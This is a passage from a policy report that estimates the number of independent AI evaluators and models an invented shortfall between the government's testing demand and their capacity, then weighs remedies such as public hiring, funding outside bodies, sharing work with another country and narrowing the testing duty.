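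Estimating the two groups separately gives the right total in this example, and Hammond and colleagues recommend dividing a population this way. But the small overlaps make the estimates fragile. If the little-known group had five shared names instead of four, its estimate would drop from 120 to 96.

When being on one list makes being on the other more likely, the estimate is too low, and the error is larger when the lists cover less of the field. Hammond and colleagues simulated a population of 1,000 with lists covering 80% and 70% of it. When they doubled the odds of being on the second list for those on the first, the average estimate was 958, about 4% too low. The same dependence between lists covering 40% and 30% of a field would make the estimate about 23% too low.

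Copying between lists can also make the estimate too low. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, studied people whom one service referred to another, and concluded that such cases "cannot be informative about the population size". If the compiler of list B copied six of the 12 shared names from list A, the official should remove those six from list B. That leaves 24 names, six of them shared, and the estimate rises to 40 × 24 / 6 = 160. Compilers therefore need to record where they found each name.

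*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, because a third lets researchers check whether the other two depend on each other. But three lists can still produce a wide range of estimates. Jones and colleagues had treatment, arrest and probation records for 192,551 problem drug users in England. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly, yet their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. Experts considered the highest figure infeasible, but they could judge this only from other evidence, such as surveys and drug-related deaths.

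Chance also affects the estimate, because the overlap is only 12 names. Even if the invented lists met every condition, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 75 to 157 organisations. The ministry should use the estimate of 100 to decide whether to keep searching, but leave the 42 unseen organisations out of its supply figure because it can't hire evaluators it hasn't identified.

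### An invented shortfall

Once the ministry has verified its list, it can compare supply with demand. Every figure in this example is invented. Six developers each release four models a year, and the ministry wants outsiders to test each model in three risk domains, such as cybersecurity, biology and deception. Each test takes ten person-weeks:

demand = 6 × 4 × 3 × 10 = 720 person-weeks a year

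The verified organisations have 60 qualified assessors, who work 44 weeks a year and spend half their time on evaluations. The rest goes on research, building new tests and administration:

nominal capacity = 60 × 44 × 0.5 = 1,320 person-weeks

That looks like nearly twice what the ministry needs. But conflicts of interest rule out 40% of it, leaving 792 person-weeks, and half of the remainder belongs to teams without access to the models:

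usable capacity = 1,320 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 396 person-weeks

shortfall = 720 − 396 = 324 person-weeks

The evaluators can do 55% of the work. This assumes that they haven't already promised any of those 396 weeks to somebody else.

A single total can understate the shortfall because it counts spare capacity in one domain against shortages in others. Each domain needs 240 person-weeks. If the usable capacity is 300 person-weeks in cybersecurity, 66 in deception and 30 in biology, cybersecurity has 60 to spare and the other two domains are short by a combined 384. Comparing totals gives a shortfall of 324, but the real shortfall is 384 because cybersecurity specialists can't do the other domains' tests.

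The calculation also treats conflicts and access as unrelated, but they may be linked, because developers often give access to organisations they already work with or pay. In the example, 528 person-weeks belong to teams with conflicts. Suppose half of the total capacity, or 660 person-weeks, has access. If every team with a conflict has access, only 132 person-weeks are usable and the shortfall is 588. If none of them does, 660 are usable and the shortfall is 60. The ministry should therefore record conflicts and access for each team and developer, and add up the usable weeks from those records instead of multiplying averages.

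### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one invented assumption at a time and keeps the others at their original values.

| Assumption | Original | Better and worse case | Shortfall in person-weeks | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Person-weeks per test | 10 | 5 and 16 | None (36 to spare) and 756 | 792 |
| Releases per developer | 4 | 3 and 6 | 144 and 684 | 540 |
| Risk domains | 3 | 2 and 4 | 84 and 564 | 480 |
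| Share of conflict-free time with access | 50% | 75% and 25% | 126 and 522 | 396 |
| Share lost to conflicts | 40% | 20% and 60% | 192 and 456 | 264 |
| Assessors | 60 | 75 and 45 | 225 and 423 | 198 |
| Share of time on evaluations | 50% | 60% and 40% | 245 and 403 | 158 |

The length of a test affects the estimated shortfall most. Repeating a test on a slightly changed model might take five person-weeks, while the invented Tarnwick Labs needs 16 for a full cyber evaluation. This ranking depends partly on the range used for each input, but demand figures also matter more when every input changes by the same percentage. A 10% increase in any demand figure adds 72 person-weeks to the shortfall, while 10% more assessors would remove only about 40.

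Counting assessors takes up much of the effort in a market survey, but it ranks near the bottom as evidence for estimating the shortfall. A ministry with limited time should first collect throughput measures, including dated records from evaluators of how many staff-days their recent tests took.

Access is the most important assumption on the supply side. If every team without a conflict had access, usable capacity would be 792 person-weeks and there would be no annual shortfall, even without new assessors. Removing every conflict but leaving access as it is would raise usable capacity to 660 person-weeks, which is still 60 too few.

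### A peak month

Because developers often release models close together, the ministry should repeat the calculation for its busiest month. If all six developers release a model in the same month, testing the models takes 6 × 3 × 10 = 180 person-weeks, but the evaluators' average usable capacity is 396 / 12 = 33 person-weeks a month. The evaluators would be 147 person-weeks short, compared with 27 in an average month.

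If all 60 evaluators postponed their other work and spent four weeks full time on evaluations, usable capacity would be 60 × 4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 72 person-weeks, still 108 short. They couldn't keep this up for long without neglecting the research that keeps their tests current.

Full access for every team without a conflict would double the 72 person-weeks to 144. A second month of access to the models would do the same, if evaluators could postpone their other work for that long. Either change alone would leave the ministry 36 person-weeks short, but both together would provide 288, which is more than enough. A planner who looked only at the annual figures would have wrongly concluded that full access was sufficient.

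### Four ways to close the gap

Adan and colleagues distinguish gaps that more resources can close from gaps that require different terms of access and control. The invented shortfall is partly of each kind, so some remedies cost much more than others for the same result:

| Remedy | Invented measure | Annual shortfall left | Main weakness |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Hire into government | 15 assessors with a legal right of access | None | May take staff from outside evaluators |
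| Fund outside bodies | 50 more assessors on present terms | None | Most of their time is unusable |
| Share work with other countries | A partner does half the tests | None | The partner may rely on the same evaluators |
| Narrow the duty | Full tests for half the releases, short checks for the rest | 36 | Some risks go untested |

The government could close the gap by hiring 15 assessors, if they had full access and no conflicts of interest. If they also spend half their time on evaluations, each would provide 22 person-weeks a year, for a total of 330. At an assumed $250,000 each, they would cost $3.75 million a year. Without a legal right of access, half of their evaluation time would be unusable too, and the government would need 30 assessors.

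Government staff can handle classified information and respond to emergencies without a new contract. But governments often struggle to match the salaries good evaluators can earn elsewhere, and a ministry that promotes the AI industry or buys a developer's products has an interest in a favourable result. Each recruit from the existing 60 assessors would also reduce outside capacity by 6.6 usable person-weeks. If every recruit came from that group, the government would need about 21 recruits rather than 15.

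Each additional outside assessor provides only 6.6 usable person-weeks on present terms, because conflicts of interest and missing access remove the other 15.4. Closing the gap by funding outside bodies would take 50 more people, nearly doubling the size of the field, and $12.5 million a year at the same salary. Some of that money would probably be better spent replacing evaluators' income from developers. Cutting the share of time lost to conflicts from 40% to 20% would add 132 person-weeks, as much as hiring 20 people.

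Rapid growth could also lower standards. To guard against this, Brundage and colleagues propose tiered accreditation and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also recommend safe harbours, legal protections for people who test systems in good faith. These would help evaluators examine public models without an invitation, but would not give them access to a developer's systems before a release.

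The ministry could share the 72 tests it plans each year with another country. If the other country does 36 of them and the ministry spends one person-week checking each report, the ministry's workload falls to 396 person-weeks (360 for testing and 36 for checking), which is exactly what its evaluators can do. Sharing is the cheapest way to keep the full set of tests, but it adds no capacity if both countries are counting on the same 60 assessors. Evaluators' contracts must also allow them to share results with both governments.

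A ministry that only reads another country's reports may lose the ability to check them. A partner country should therefore have the right and the equipment to rerun a sample of the tests. It should also do its own testing where local languages or local kinds of fraud matter.

The ministry could narrow the duty by requiring full tests for only two of each developer's four annual releases and a check of two person-weeks per domain for the others. Demand would fall to 360 + 72 = 432 person-weeks, which still exceeds usable capacity by 36. This change could take effect sooner than the other remedies and needs no new staff. The regulator should decide which releases need a full test, since a developer has an incentive to call a major change a minor one.

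A ministry that narrows the duty may be tempted to keep cutting the required tests until they match the supply of evaluators, then announce that the shortage is over. It should keep publishing the gap against the original 720 person-weeks so that legislators can see what the country has decided not to test.

A combination of remedies would probably work better than any single one. Five government assessors with a legal right of access would provide 110 person-weeks. A partner that took a quarter of the tests would save 162 person-weeks, after subtracting the time spent checking its reports, and eight more outside assessors would add about 53. Together these would close the annual gap of 324 person-weeks.

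In the peak month, the same combination would be about 38 person-weeks short even if everyone worked full time on evaluations. If the ministry let evaluators finish the least urgent of the three domains after release, they could complete the work still due before release, but one risk would go unexamined for the first weeks of public use.

### When to redo the calculation

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and want those findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. The ministry should treat the shortfall estimate the same way, publishing it with the definition of the task, the source and date of each figure, and the changes that would make it obsolete.

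The ministry can use the arithmetic to help set those limits. In the invented example, a seventh developer would add 120 person-weeks to the shortfall, and losing five outside assessors would add 33. If the ministry recalculates whenever a change moves the shortfall by more than 10%, or about 32 person-weeks, either event would trigger a recalculation. It should also set a fixed date for recalculating, perhaps three months ahead, because smaller changes can add up without any one of them reaching the limit.
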